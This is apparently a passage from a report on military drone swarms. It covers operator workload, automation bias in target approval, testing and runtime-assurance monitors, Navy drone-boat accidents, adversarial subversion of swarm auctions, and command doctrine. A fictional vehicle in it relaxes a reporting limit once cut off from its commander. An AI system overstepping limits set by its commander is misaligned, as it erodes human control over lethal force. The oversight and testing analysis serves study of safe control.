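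The longest overload, on 17 November, lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. By then the mobile network had been failing for most of an hour, and the team was restarting the system with only 30 simulated vehicles. The commander was trying to issue orders that the system was not carrying out. The number of vehicles was evidently a poor guide to the commander's workload.

The commanders' comments support this. Both said that choosing individual vehicles for a task added to their workload. One felt "red lined" when he or she could not trust the automatic allocation, for example because it assigned real drones along with simulated ones. That commander had to pick out only the simulated drones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew near the real ones. On another occasion, position reports arrived at least half a minute late, and the commander kept assigning tasks anyway, which he or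 she described as "flying blind".

Adams and colleagues report that the two commanders completed their missions, but give no score for how well the missions went and no comparison with smaller groups or less experienced operators. Both commanders were developers of the system, so their performance is probably close to the best case.

### The people behind the single operator

The Northrop Grumman team reported an even higher ratio. At the same exercise, one user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. But Taranta and colleagues also describe how, over five large exercises, their team had settled into five human roles:

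- a swarm commander, who set objectives and adapted the mission plan without commanding the vehicles directly;
- a swarm operator, who turned the plan into tactics for the vehicles;
- a swarm health engineer, who watched the network and dealt with faulty vehicles;
- a field operations officer, who managed launch, recovery, repairs and safety;
- field support staff, who collected the vehicles and prepared them for the next launch.

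The team divided the work according to how much responsibility it found one person could carry without overload. The "one" in one-to-174 is therefore only the swarm operator. With one person in each role, the ratio would be about 35 vehicles per person, and the actual figure was lower because several people provided field support. Taranta and colleagues expect the need for field support to shrink as the technology matures, and they think the field operations officer was needed partly because of test conditions. They do not say the same about the health engineer, who handles individual problems that a group order cannot solve.

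The Raytheon BBN team had similar help. Other people watched for safety, changed batteries and ran the dispatcher, and a team leader told the commander which tactics to issue. In combat so far, the ratio of drones to people has been lower. The Ukrainian unit that used Swarmer's software had three people for a group of three drones.

### When the group grows or shrinks

Fan-out treats the size of the group as fixed, but it changes as vehicles crash, run out of power and return. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, April 2026) reports two online experiments on how such changes affect the person watching. Participants saw seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7.

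The first experiment had 16 participants and 4 to 20 drones. The number of drones changed by two or stayed the same from one clip to the next. The second experiment had 18 participants, 8 to 24 drones, and changes of up to 16. For each group size, the researchers compared ratings after a change with ratings when the previous clip had the same number of drones.

After small increases in the number of vehicles, participants generally reported the same workload or less. After small decreases, they tended to report the same workload or more, as if some of the earlier effort persisted. Both effects disappeared when the number changed by eight or more. When it changed by eight, accuracy fell after every increase and rose after every decrease. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change shocks people into a mental reset, and they recommend adding vehicles gradually where possible.

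The evidence for a reset is thin. The paper reports no significance tests, and participants who simply gave a number close to their previous one would produce the same pattern for small changes. Participants also only had to watch, which software could mostly do. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge this and say that operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and handling new problems. Still, it would be unwise to assume that an operator who has just lost two of twenty drones has more attention to spare.

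### Neglect benevolence

The fan-out calculation also depends on the assumption that a vehicle left alone eventually does worse. But a group that coordinates by local rules may do better for a while when left alone, because it needs time to settle after each order. Phillip Walker and colleagues described this effect in 2012 and called it neglect benevolence.

In the flock where A, B and C start at 9, 6 and 0 m/s and gradually match speeds, for example, an order for radio silence does much less harm if the operator waits before giving it. Suppose the silence lasts one minute, during which each vehicle keeps its last speed. If the operator gives the order at once, the gap between A and C grows by 540 m. After three rounds of adjustment, the gap would grow by 160 m, and after ten rounds by about 9 m.

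Waiting is hard because the group looks most disorderly when it most needs to be left alone. The visitors' day at Fort Campbell was a loosely similar case. Launching many vehicles at once usually left some of them blocking one another's paths, and the commander would normally wait for them to resolve this themselves. With visitors watching, the commander stepped in earlier, and the workload estimates reached overload within the first five minutes. Adams and colleagues do not report whether the vehicles would have cleared the launch area sooner without intervention, so the episode illustrates the temptation to intervene more than the effect of doing so.

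An operator can also wait too long, for instance while the flock settles on a speed that is wrong for the mission. An order to stop an attack has to go out immediately, regardless of its effect on the formation. A useful display would therefore show whether the group is still settling and predict the effect of sending an order now or a minute later.

### Automation bias

Reducing the operator's work can cause a different problem, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's proposals despite evidence that they are wrong. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, compared four levels of autonomy and found signs of it. They analysed results from 41 people, each of whom supervised four simulated drones in four five-minute missions. The drones photographed possible targets, which had to be labelled as friendly, enemy or neutral. At the end of each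 mission, the participant chose a route without enemies for a convoy.

| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who labels a target | The person | The person, after a suggestion from the drone | The drone, if the person confirms | The drone; the person may change it afterwards |
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload, 0 to 100 | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
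| Wrong route chosen | 4 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 1 of 41 | 2 of 41 |

Consent and veto both gave better accuracy and lower workload than the other two levels, with no significant difference between consent and veto. They differed in how well participants caught the drones' mistakes. In each mission the drones missed two targets and, at every level except manual, mislabeled two. The more the drones did, the more often participants left wrong labels uncorrected, most often under veto. Participants also found the fewest missed targets under veto, although they had more time to look and knew that the drones would be wrong about one time in ten.

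Rebensky and colleagues recommend consent for identifying targets, which keeps the human in the loop. The results support that choice over veto, but participants let some wrong labels through even under consent. A person can confirm a label without checking it. The missions were short and simulated, and more than half of the participants had never flown a drone. The researchers excluded six people with extreme scores for trust or distrust, who might have behaved differently.

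Fan-out also has a weakness as a design target, because it can rise when automation bias leads operators to check less carefully. If an operator cuts each 30-second check to 10 seconds, the fan-out in the first example rises from nine to 25, even if the operator has stopped looking at the pictures.

### What a high ratio means for human control

The OFFSET exercises are good evidence that one trained person can launch, redirect and recall a large group of vehicles if the software chooses the vehicles and handles most of their problems. They provide almost no evidence about whether that person could judge each use of force separately. The vehicles recognised hostile people by matching printed tags to a list, and the commander did not have to study live video. Adams and colleagues say that less reliable recognition might increase the workload, but they could not measure by how much.

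Suppose each of the 174 vehicles in the Northrop Grumman test proposed one target an hour, and the operator took 30 seconds to check each proposal. Checking one hour's proposals would take 87 minutes. At 10 seconds each, it would take 29 minutes, which is feasible, but 10 seconds is little time to look for civilians or question whether the target was labeled correctly. One person can therefore command a large armed group and carefully approve every shot only if shots are rare or others share the checking.

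If the vehicles act while the operator watches, they don't have to queue for approval, but the operator has to notice a mistake and stop it in time. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), which describes software that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft, lists a human with authority to override among its requirements for safety-critical AI. That authority is easy to specify for a team of any size, but it would have helped little at Fort Campbell when position reports were half a minute old, because a drone flying at 10 m/s covers 300 m in that time.

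Evaluators could test how many vehicles one operator can supervise by inserting wrong targets at a known rate, increasing the number of vehicles, and recording how many errors the operator catches and how long it takes to stop an attack. The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator contest would be a natural place to start. The results would show at what group size operators stop catching mistakes when they approve targets, though they would not settle what counts as adequate human judgement.

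## Predicting and testing group behaviour

An operator who cannot watch every vehicle must rely on a prediction of what the group will do. The prediction can cover each vehicle's path, the result the group will achieve, or the limits that no vehicle will cross. For the search by A, B and C, what people can know before launch depends on the architecture.

| | Paths | Result | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
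| Script | Known to the second | 20, if nothing changes | Checked on the ground |
| Central planner | Depend on reports during the flight | 20, if scores and links are good | Software on each vehicle can enforce them |
| Auction | Depend on bids during the flight | 17, if the scores are as expected | As above |
| Local rule with random waits | Unknown | 20 or 12 | As above |

Only a script lets people predict every vehicle's path, and the prediction holds only while the vehicles can follow the script. The Melbourne drones could not do so in strong wind.

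People can know the limits on where drones will go without knowing the paths they will take, as with the box of air that Perdix's planners used. If B waits a random time before each move, nobody can say where it will be in ten minutes, but software on board can still keep it west of the river, and villagers on the east bank need no other prediction. A limit has to be narrow to be useful, though. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams* notes that a machine's functions and capabilities bound how much its behaviour can vary, but for a drone with fuel for 20 km, that bound includes everywhere within 20 km.

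### Why testers cannot try everything

Six vehicles that can each be in one of ten modes, such as "searching" or "going home", have 10⁶ joint modes. Each of the 30 one-way radio links between them may also be working or not, which multiplies the total by 2³⁰ to give about 10¹⁵ combinations. A computer that checked a million combinations a second would need about 34 years to check them all. This count leaves out the vehicles' positions and the order in which things happen.

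The surroundings add more combinations. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that an autonomous system could easily meet billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, bystanders, friendly forces and enemy actions. It also warns against relying on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a test has run. A test can run every line without trying the combination of conditions that causes a failure.

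Testing vehicles one at a time is not enough to predict how the group will behave. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for explaining how the rules of individual robots produce the behaviour of the group. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires testers of autonomous weapons to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". The department advises them to combine evidence from several methods, because no single method is sufficient.

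### Simulation campaigns

A simulation campaign tests a sample of the possible missions. It could go like this:

1. Testers write each requirement as something a computer can check, such as "no vehicle crosses the river".
2. They list the conditions that may vary, with a range for each.
3. They choose combinations of conditions and run each one many times with different delays and lost messages.
4. They search around the failures and near misses to find where the behaviour changes.
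5. They repeat some of the runs with real processors and vehicles, and correct the simulator where the results differ.

Twenty conditions, each present or absent, allow about a million combinations, but eight well-chosen test runs can include every present-or-absent combination for each pair of conditions. These runs may miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, and they cannot include a condition that nobody listed.

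Showing that failures are rare takes many simulated runs. If 1,000 independent runs produce no failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 100,000, they need about 300,000 runs without a failure. Both figures apply only to the mix of conditions in the simulator. If an enemy jams the group more often than the simulator did, the real rate may be much higher.

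The Department of Defense guidebook describes simulations that run faster than real time over trillions of scenarios. If each scenario took a millisecond to compute, a trillion would take 10,000 processors about 28 hours. But simulating a 20-minute search in a millisecond means running more than a million times faster than real time, so the simulator would have to leave out most of the physics. Such simulations could find faults in the rules for dividing work but would not reliably predict how drones behave in gusts. The department's policy is to accredit each simulation only for a specific use.

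### Model checking

Model checking examines every state of a simplified system, not just a sample. The local rule that sends a vehicle from a shared area to the better of the other two is small enough to check by hand. Three vehicles, each in one of three areas, give 3³ = 27 states. The checker lists them, applies the rule to each, and follows the states that result.

In six states, each vehicle is alone in its area and the division is complete. The other 21 all end in the same loop, in which A searches area 2 while B and C move together between areas 1 and 3. This rule therefore never separates all three vehicles if any two share an area, and the group that got stuck earlier would have got stuck from any of these 21 states.

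A probabilistic model checker can examine the version with random waits. If the vehicles start in their favourite areas and either vehicle in a pair is equally likely to leave first, the chance that they keep moving forever is zero, and they stop after three moves on average. Simulation would also have suggested this, but only the exhaustive check can rule out the group getting stuck from a starting position that nobody thought to simulate.

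The method quickly becomes impractical as the number of vehicles grows. If each vehicle can be in any of 100 map squares, three vehicles have a million joint positions and ten have 10²⁰. In 2012, Clare Dixon and colleagues checked a rule for keeping a robot swarm within radio range, but they could handle only a few robots on a small grid.

If the vehicles are interchangeable, the checker can record how many are in each mode and ignore which ones they are. This reduces the million joint modes of six vehicles to 5,005, but it still leaves about 4 trillion for 100 vehicles. It also discards information about where each vehicle is. For some restricted kinds of rule, mathematicians can prove that a result for a small group holds for every larger one, but no program can do this for all rules.

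A proof about the rules is also only as reliable as the match between the model and the vehicle. Such a proof would not have helped on Golden Horde's first flight, because the bombs carried the wrong software. Learned policies have no readable rules from which to build such a model.

### A monitor that enforces a boundary

In runtime assurance, a simple monitor on the vehicle can override the complex software during the mission. Grosvenor and colleagues describe the usual form, the Simplex architecture, in which a decision module switches control to a verified fallback when the vehicle approaches the edge of its safe range.

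For a quadcopter that must not cross the river, the fallback could be to brake and hover. The monitor takes over when the distance to the river is no more than

*vt* + *v*² / (2*a*) + *e*

where *v* is the speed towards the river, *t* is the longest delay before braking starts, *a* is the deceleration and *e* is the largest position error. At 15 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 seconds, a deceleration of 3 m/s² and an error of 5 m, the monitor has to act 45.5 m from the river. At 5 m/s it can wait until about 10 m. It returns control once the drone has moved well clear, so that the two programs do not keep taking over from each other. The failsafe at the Orlando show, by contrast, cut the motors of a fast drone only after it had crossed the boundary.

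Engineers have to verify the monitor, the brakes and the position data, but they don't have to predict what the mission software will command, so the same boundary holds whether B gets its orders from a planner, an auction or a learned policy. The guarantee would fail if a strong tailwind halved the deceleration or an enemy shifted the drone's satellite position reading by 60 m.

A monitor can forbid an action but cannot ensure that the group completes its task. Ten drones hovering beside the river obey the limit but don't search the area. A fallback that is safe for one vehicle may also endanger another. For example, vehicle B may be following 10 m behind vehicle A, both at 15 m/s, when A brakes. If B brakes equally hard 0.2 seconds later, the gap shrinks by 3 m. If B relies on a radio warning that arrives a second late, it needs a gap of at least 15 m to stop safely, so it hits A. Engineers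 therefore have to check the monitors together, including what happens when messages are lost.

### The US Navy's drone-boat accidents

Ordinary faults can cause accidents in multi-vehicle tests, as happened twice off California in 2025. In one accident, on 23 June, support boats were towing uncrewed boats out of a harbour when one of the uncrewed boats accelerated and capsized the boat towing it. The captain was thrown into the water but declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that an "inadvertent command" had turned on the engine, but did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical fault (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

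In her book *Project Maven*, quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were …* (2026), Manson writes that an investigation traced the accident to an operator on the dock who had mistakenly sent a message that disabled a safety lock. The boat then switched into autonomy mode, which required it to stay 80 m from all other objects. It sped up while still tied to the towboat, whose captain could not take control.

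A separation rule meant to prevent collisions helped cause an accident, because a boat can move away safely only if it is free to move. Simulations that combined "under tow" with "autonomy on" might have revealed this problem, but testers relying on the lock had little reason to try that combination. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently.

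In July, two uncrewed boats from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea, collided during another Navy test. Reuters reported that one had stalled and officials were trying to fix a software glitch when the other struck it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the struck boat as adrift and the other as approaching at high speed.

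A single anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error had combined in both accidents, and that onboard systems had failed to communicate properly with external autonomy software. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment.

| | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The separation rule acted on a boat under tow, according to Manson | A glitch stalled one boat |
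| Communications | A remote message disabled the lock, according to Manson; Reuters' source also reports breakdowns between programs | Reuters' source reports breakdowns between programs, without details |
| Human | An operator on the dock sent the message by mistake, according to Manson | Reuters' source reports human error, without details |

None of these accounts explains why the second boat in July failed to avoid the first. It may not have detected the stationary boat, or it may have detected it but been unable to turn in time, and each problem would need a different repair. Reuters also reported that the Defense Innovation Unit had paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. The pause does not show that L3Harris's software caused either accident, and the company said it stood behind the product's safety.

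We can learn little about auctions or swarming rules from either accident. Manson writes that the programme's leaders were not yet comfortable sending a boat into a scenario that required it to coordinate with other vehicles. Before they reached that stage, the boats had trouble with mode switches, a stalled neighbour and messages between programs from different suppliers, all of which any architecture has to handle correctly.

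### When the other side is also autonomous

A force can test its own vehicles thoroughly and still not know how they will behave against an enemy's autonomous vehicles, because each side's actions become the other's inputs. For example, Blue's software might send three drones for every two Red drones it detects, while Red's sends four for every three of Blue's. Two Red drones bring out three Blue ones, which bring out four Red ones, then six Blue, and so on. After each side has responded five times, Red has 64 drones in the air. In Blue's tests, against two Red drones that did not respond, the software would have sent three drones and stopped.

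In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs produced a spiral of this kind, driving the Amazon price of a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*, above $23 million. One program set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, while the second set its price just below the first's. Each rule was reasonable when the competitor's price did not change.

Testers can build an opposing force, and the Department of Defense advises them to examine how several threats act together. However, Blue's testers have to guess the rules in Red's software, and Red can change those rules after the first battle. A human team that adapts its tactics during the tests would be a better check than a fixed set of simulated enemies, but it cannot reproduce software that only Red has seen.

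Limits help here because some of them do not depend on what Red does. If Blue needs a person's approval to launch more than ten drones, the spiral stops at ten on Blue's side until someone approves more. But an enemy who learns a limit can exploit it. For example, an enemy who knew that an uncrewed boat kept 80 m from every object could herd it with a few cheap motorboats.

### False data and compromised members

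An enemy may also feed the group false information or take over one of its members. Testers can prepare for known attacks by altering sensor readings and injecting software faults, as the Department of Defense recommends, but they cannot simulate an attack that nobody has thought of.

An enemy that takes over the central planner controls every task. It could send A, B and C home, which reduces the total to 0, or order an armed group towards its own side's troops. Only the checks on board each vehicle could block such orders.

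An enemy usually gains less by taking over one peer, but an auction without safeguards is an exception. If C falsely bids 100 for each of the three areas, A and B give them all up and the total is again 0. The designers can allow only one area per vehicle and reject any bid above 10, the highest plausible score. C can still bid 10 for area 1 and, if the tie-break favours it, win the area and search nothing. A then goes to area 2 and B to area 3, for a total of 9. Even with these safeguards, C does more harm by lying than by crashing, because after a crash A and B could have held the auction again and scored 13.

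Vehicles can detect a liar by comparing messages if the group is large enough. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease showed in 1982 that, without signed messages, a group can be sure of reaching agreement only if more than two-thirds of its members are honest. A group of three, such as A, B and C, therefore cannot tolerate even one liar. Digital signatures help because they stop C from misreporting what A sent, although C can still lie about what it saw itself.

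The likelihood of a takeover matters as well as the damage. A planner at headquarters can have guards and a protected network, whereas a drone may come down intact in enemy territory with its keys and software on board. If all the drones run the same software, a flaw that the enemy finds in one also exists in the rest, so even a fleet with no central planner can have a single point of failure. Grosvenor and colleagues note that the nuclear industry treats faults shared by identical copies as its main concern with digital controls, and defends against them by using systems with different designs.

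A vehicle can send false data without being taken over by an adversary, for example when a decoy deceives its camera. A central planner has an advantage if it receives reports from several angles, because it can detect disagreements between them. Comparing reports doesn't help if a false satellite signal shifts every vehicle's estimated position by the same amount.

### Certifying the limits or the whole behaviour

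In Vásárhelyi's comparison, central control is easier to test and certify than decentralised control, but his evidence comes mostly from scripted shows. If a central planner reassigns tasks during the mission, an inspector cannot check every path in advance. The planner's decisions are still easier to investigate than those of a decentralised group, because testers can replay them from one computer's log. When vehicles assign tasks by auction, testers have to reconstruct which messages each vehicle had received at each moment.

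The opposing argument is that an inspector needs to certify only the limits, which each vehicle can enforce under any architecture. The evidence for this comes mostly from single craft. The US Air Force has fitted F-16s with a system that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and credits it with saving several pilots. Grosvenor and colleagues cite similar work on spacecraft. An F-16 can measure its distance from the ground without messages from other aircraft. The system's record is therefore much better evidence for limits that a vehicle can measure for itself, such as a boundary or a minimum height, than for limits on the group, such as "no more than two weapons per target".

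Neither body of evidence covers an armed group under jamming. Certifying that a group will stay within its limits may be enough for drones mapping an empty forest, where the worst outcome within those limits is an incomplete map. For an attack on air defences meant to clear the way for crewed aircraft, the commander also needs evidence about whether the group will disable the missiles, because it can obey every limit and still leave them working.

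The Department of Defense guidebook suggests certifying systems task by task, much as people earn qualifications during training. Inspectors could approve a group for searching, later for following a vehicle, and perhaps never for attacking. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests of such systems.

Software updates complicate any certificate. Under Directive 3000.09, changes made after the first operational tests require new checks that critical safety features still work. Programmers may produce updates faster than testers can assess them, a problem that *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* describes for military software in general. Keeping the monitor separate from the mission software reduces the amount of retesting. If an update changes how B chooses an area but leaves the monitor, brakes and position sensors alone, the engineers'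 calculation for the river still holds. Testers would still have to measure the group's search result again, because it may have changed completely.

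## Military doctrine on delegating decisions to machines

Commanders have never been able to predict exactly what their subordinates will do in battle, but they still delegate decisions to them. Doctrine, the official guidance on how to fight and command, sets out how much they should delegate. Most Western doctrine favours delegating a lot, but it was written with human subordinates in mind.

### Mission command

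Napoleon's army crushed Prussia's in 1806, and Prussian reformers partly blamed officers who had waited for orders while the French moved. Over the following decades the Prussian army developed *Auftragstaktik*, or command by mission. Helmuth von Moltke, who headed the general staff from 1857 to 1888, directed armies too large and scattered for one headquarters to control, so he told his generals what to achieve and left the method to them.

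Mission command descends from this practice. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), NATO has made mission command its overarching philosophy of command, though member armies differ considerably in how they apply it. Its core is the commander's intent, which Australian doctrine, the doctrine the paper relies on most, describes as a clear and concise statement of an operation's purpose, method and end state.

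Suppose an officer orders a search of areas 1, 2 and 3 because a hiker is missing and may not survive the night. B, in area 1, photographs a rucksack beside a path that leads into area 2. A human searcher who knew the purpose would probably follow the path, but one who knew only the task might finish area 1 first.

A subordinate needs what doctrine calls shared understanding, which means seeing the problem as the commander does and so recognising which details matter. The subordinate also needs disciplined initiative, which means acting without orders in a way that serves the commander's intent. This can include departing from an order that no longer serves it. Armies like to retell a story in which a Prussian prince rebuked a major who had excused a blunder by pointing to his orders. The prince said the king had made the man a major because he would know when not to obey.

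All of this requires mutual trust. The commander relies on the subordinate's competence, and the subordinate relies on the commander's support if a reasonable decision turns out badly.

### Whether a machine qualifies

Robert Bunker rated machines against the US Army's principles of mission command in 2020. Hepworth and colleagues revised his ratings and compared the principles as they appear in the doctrine of NATO, Australia, the United States, Britain, New Zealand and Canada.

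| Principle | Doctrines that list it | Can a machine meet it? Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | 5 of 6 | No | No |
| Shared understanding | 5 of 6 | Yes and no | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | 5 of 6 | Yes and no | Yes |
| Mission orders | 3 of 6 | Yes and no | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | 3 of 6 | Yes and no | Yes, within set bounds |
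| Risk acceptance | 3 of 6 | Yes | Yes |

A machine cannot meet a requirement for mutual trust because it cannot trust its commander. This may matter less than it seems, since a drone does not hesitate out of fear for its career. The commander's trust in the drone is the harder problem. An officer who has trained with a lieutenant for two years has some idea of how the lieutenant behaves under pressure, but confidence in a machine has to come from tests, and a single software update can make those tests out of date.

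Soldiers may also trust a machine for the wrong reasons. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant. The soldiers decide it has bonded with him, but it follows him because a quirk in its training makes it favour familiar data.

The rating for shared understanding looks too high. Hepworth and colleagues point out that researchers measure it only in humans, with questionnaires, and that nobody has formally defined it for machines. A drone's model of the mission could include three areas, a deadline and a river, but still assign no importance to a rucksack. An orchestrator could also translate commander's intent, like the order "area 1 matters most", into different numbers and therefore different plans.

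Both ratings for risk acceptance also combine estimating a risk with deciding whether to accept it. Software can estimate that a route has a 10% chance of detection. Deciding that 10% is acceptable is a judgement about what the mission is worth, and the machine doesn't suffer the consequences if that judgement is wrong.

The evidence for the revised ratings is a fictional story. A soldier lies unconscious after an attack, and helicopters cannot reach him. His commander tells an uncrewed ground vehicle to take him to surgery, chooses one of three routes it proposes, and asks it to put concealment ahead of speed. The vehicle must notify the commander if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. When dust could reveal its position, it slows down, which adds only 2–3%, and reports the change. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle's message doesn't get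 through, so it takes the detour without waiting, and the commander approves once contact returns.

Hepworth and colleagues wrote the story, so they could make the vehicle's judgement correct. The story illustrates their idea but is not evidence that a real vehicle would judge correctly. A playbook could also handle most of the journey, with 5% as a trigger for sending a message.

The detour matters because the vehicle relaxed a limit once it was cut off. On a 40-minute journey, 7% instead of 5% adds 48 seconds, and few people would object. It would be far more serious if an armed vehicle relaxed a rule about asking before it fired. Designers could therefore make commanders mark each limit as soft or hard, and have a runtime-assurance monitor enforce the hard ones. Someone would then have to foresee which limits might need to be relaxed, and that judgment is much of what mission command was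 supposed to leave to the subordinate.

### The case for meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues want "meaningful human command" to replace "meaningful human control", the phrase that has dominated the debate about autonomous weapons. They define control as direct oversight of a system's actions, with the ability to intervene. Under command, a machine acts by itself within the bounds of a person's intent. Devitt introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023 with a somewhat different proposal, "advance control directives". These would set out beforehand what a weapon may do in various situations, much as patients use advance directives to tell doctors what treatment to give.

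There are three arguments for delegating more decisions to machines. Constant supervision requires a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam. It also slows decisions, so a force that insists on it gives up some of the speed for which it bought the machines. Finally, armies already assign responsibility through command. A general does not watch every platoon but remains accountable for the orders the platoons carry out.

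The argument about links is the strongest, and it fits what happens to a central planner under jamming. But it shows only that the machine needs some rule for acting alone, and that rule could be to keep searching with its weapon locked. The value of speed also depends on the target, since a few seconds matter against an incoming missile but rarely against a bridge.

Command still requires communication, which Hepworth and colleagues list as one of three requirements for their approach. The commander has to know what the machine can do before issuing an intent, and the machine has to report back how it has interpreted that intent. Much of the communication therefore shifts to before the mission, when jamming is less likely.

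When a commander delegates a mission to a machine, the machine may divide it up and delegate the parts to other machines. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the US definition of an autonomous weapon should cover software that does this as well as munitions. Any program that can select and engage targets after activation would count, even if it did so only by directing other vehicles. Otherwise, reviewers could examine every drone in a group without examining the software that directs them.

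### Who answers for the machine's decision

A human subordinate who accepts a mission also accepts responsibility for how he or she carries it out, and may have to explain those actions to a court martial. A machine cannot answer for its actions or suffer punishment. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that using a weapon that learns is therefore wrong, because nobody would be responsible for the deaths it caused. Its designers cannot foresee everything it will do, so it seems unfair to blame them for an act they neither intended nor predicted, and the commander did not choose that act either.

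Hepworth and colleagues reply that there is no such gap, because people design, test, approve and deploy the machine, so a chain of human decisions always leads to its use. They would hold both the individual operator and the unit accountable, the unit through its training, procedures and controls.

Commanders in most Western forces may delegate authority but stay responsible for the result. This rule works well when a commander is careless. Sending a machine on a mission its tests never covered is a human mistake, whatever the machine does afterwards. The rule works less well when everyone acted reasonably and the machine still misread a situation. If a human lieutenant had made the choice, investigators could at least examine the lieutenant's judgement. Making the unit accountable may spread the blame so widely that nobody has a strong reason to prevent the next mistake.

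A force could narrow the gap by naming, before launch, the officer accountable for each delegated decision and the tester who vouches for the machine's ability to make it. According to CSIS, the US presidential memorandum NSPM-11 already places accountability at every level of command. That helps only if each level knows which decisions it is accountable for.

### The US Air Force formula

The US Air Force adapted mission command to aircraft in Air Force Doctrine Publication 1 (2021), which summarises the approach as centralised command, distributed control and decentralised execution. The Air Force had taught "centralised control and decentralised execution" for decades, so the main change was to separate control from command and distribute it.

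Under centralised command, one air commander holds authority over the whole air effort and sets its priorities, which stops scarce aircraft from being split among many local fights. Distributed control lets that commander delegate planning and coordination to regional headquarters, which can keep assigning missions if missiles destroy the main operations centre or jamming isolates it. Decentralised execution leaves tactical choices, such as how to approach a target, to those carrying out the mission, such as pilots.

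In *Designing for Doctrine*, Enloe, a US Air Force captain and engineer, argues that swarm software should follow the same formula. He objects to drone shows as a military model because they centralise execution, with one system determining where every drone goes. He also objects to linking all the drones so that they share everything, because he thinks this makes them depend on a constant flow of data. He wants each drone to navigate and avoid collisions by itself, even without GPS or a radio. The group would then follow flocking rules like those of Craig Reynolds, and people would direct it by setting its size, fuel limits, manoeuvres and rules of engagement.

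He also argues that this hasn't happened because engineers and senior officers like precise, predictable behaviour, and companies build what the contract specifies. He therefore wants self-reliance written into the requirements before development starts.

That advice is sound, since a contractor has little reason to pay for sensors that only matter under jamming. But Enloe thinks an effective military swarm needs only rules for navigating and keeping the drones apart, and such rules do not divide tasks among the drones. He reports no tests and does not discuss who would approve an attack.

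The formula also fits methods other than flocking, such as auctions. An F-22 pilot who tells an uncrewed jet to patrol a set area is exercising distributed control, and the jet executes the order locally. Even the Melbourne show drones executed their paths locally, but they could not change the plan, whereas the doctrine assumes that a pilot can.

### Mosaic warfare

Mosaic warfare, a DARPA concept, would change both the force and how people command it. DARPA compares today's force to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each expensive ship or aircraft fits one place. A mosaic force would have many smaller units with one or two functions each, and commanders could combine them differently for every task.

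A commander with four sensors, four jammers and four launchers can form a team with one of each in 64 ways. There are 1,728 ways to assign separate teams to two different tasks at the same time, and 13,824 ways for three. An enemy would struggle to guess which combination to expect, but no officer could compare them all.

*Mosaic Warfare* (2020), a study by Bryan Clark, Dan Patt and Harrison Schramm at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, proposes "human command and machine control". The commander sets the task and its limits. Software finds suitable units within reach and proposes ways to combine them, and the commander picks a proposal or changes it. Commanders take charge of whichever units they can contact, instead of depending on a network that connects everyone to a fixed hierarchy.

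Clark, Patt and Schramm connect this to a weakness of mission command. A junior officer who loses contact with headquarters also loses its planning staff, and may fall back on familiar tactics that the enemy expects. Planning software could do part of the staff's work. This would put something like a central planner with each commander, whereas Hepworth and colleagues leave more of the planning to the vehicle itself.

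The study tested the idea in wargames that compared a conventional force using ordinary staff planning with a mosaic force using simulated planning software. It reported that the mosaic approach let players decide faster and carry out more actions at once. This is a reasonable first test of whether officers could work this way, but it cannot show that the software would work, because its performance was assumed. The two sides of the comparison also differed in both forces and planning method, so the software's contribution is unclear. Patt had previously helped run the DARPA office behind the concept.

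People may also resist taking directions from the software. Hepworth and colleagues cite a survey in which US military cadets were more willing to serve in teams where humans directed the machines than in teams where machines directed the humans. A mosaic planner would assign tasks to crewed units too. The commander would formally remain in command by approving the assignments, but automation bias could leave most of the decision to the software.

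### China's "intelligentised" warfare

Chinese military writers divide modern warfare into stages. Mechanised warfare relied on engines and armour, and "informatised" warfare links weapons and sensors through networks. In "intelligentised" warfare, artificial intelligence takes over more of the analysis and decisions. China's 2019 defence white paper said that this last stage was approaching. In 2022, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress that the country would speed up its development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces.

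It is harder to say how the People's Liberation Army (PLA) would divide decisions between people and machines, because its operational regulations are secret. Outsiders rely on textbooks, journals and army newspapers, whose writers may be arguing for policies the PLA has not adopted. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) describes PLA thinkers who expect combat to become too fast for people to follow, which would push them towards supervising machines.

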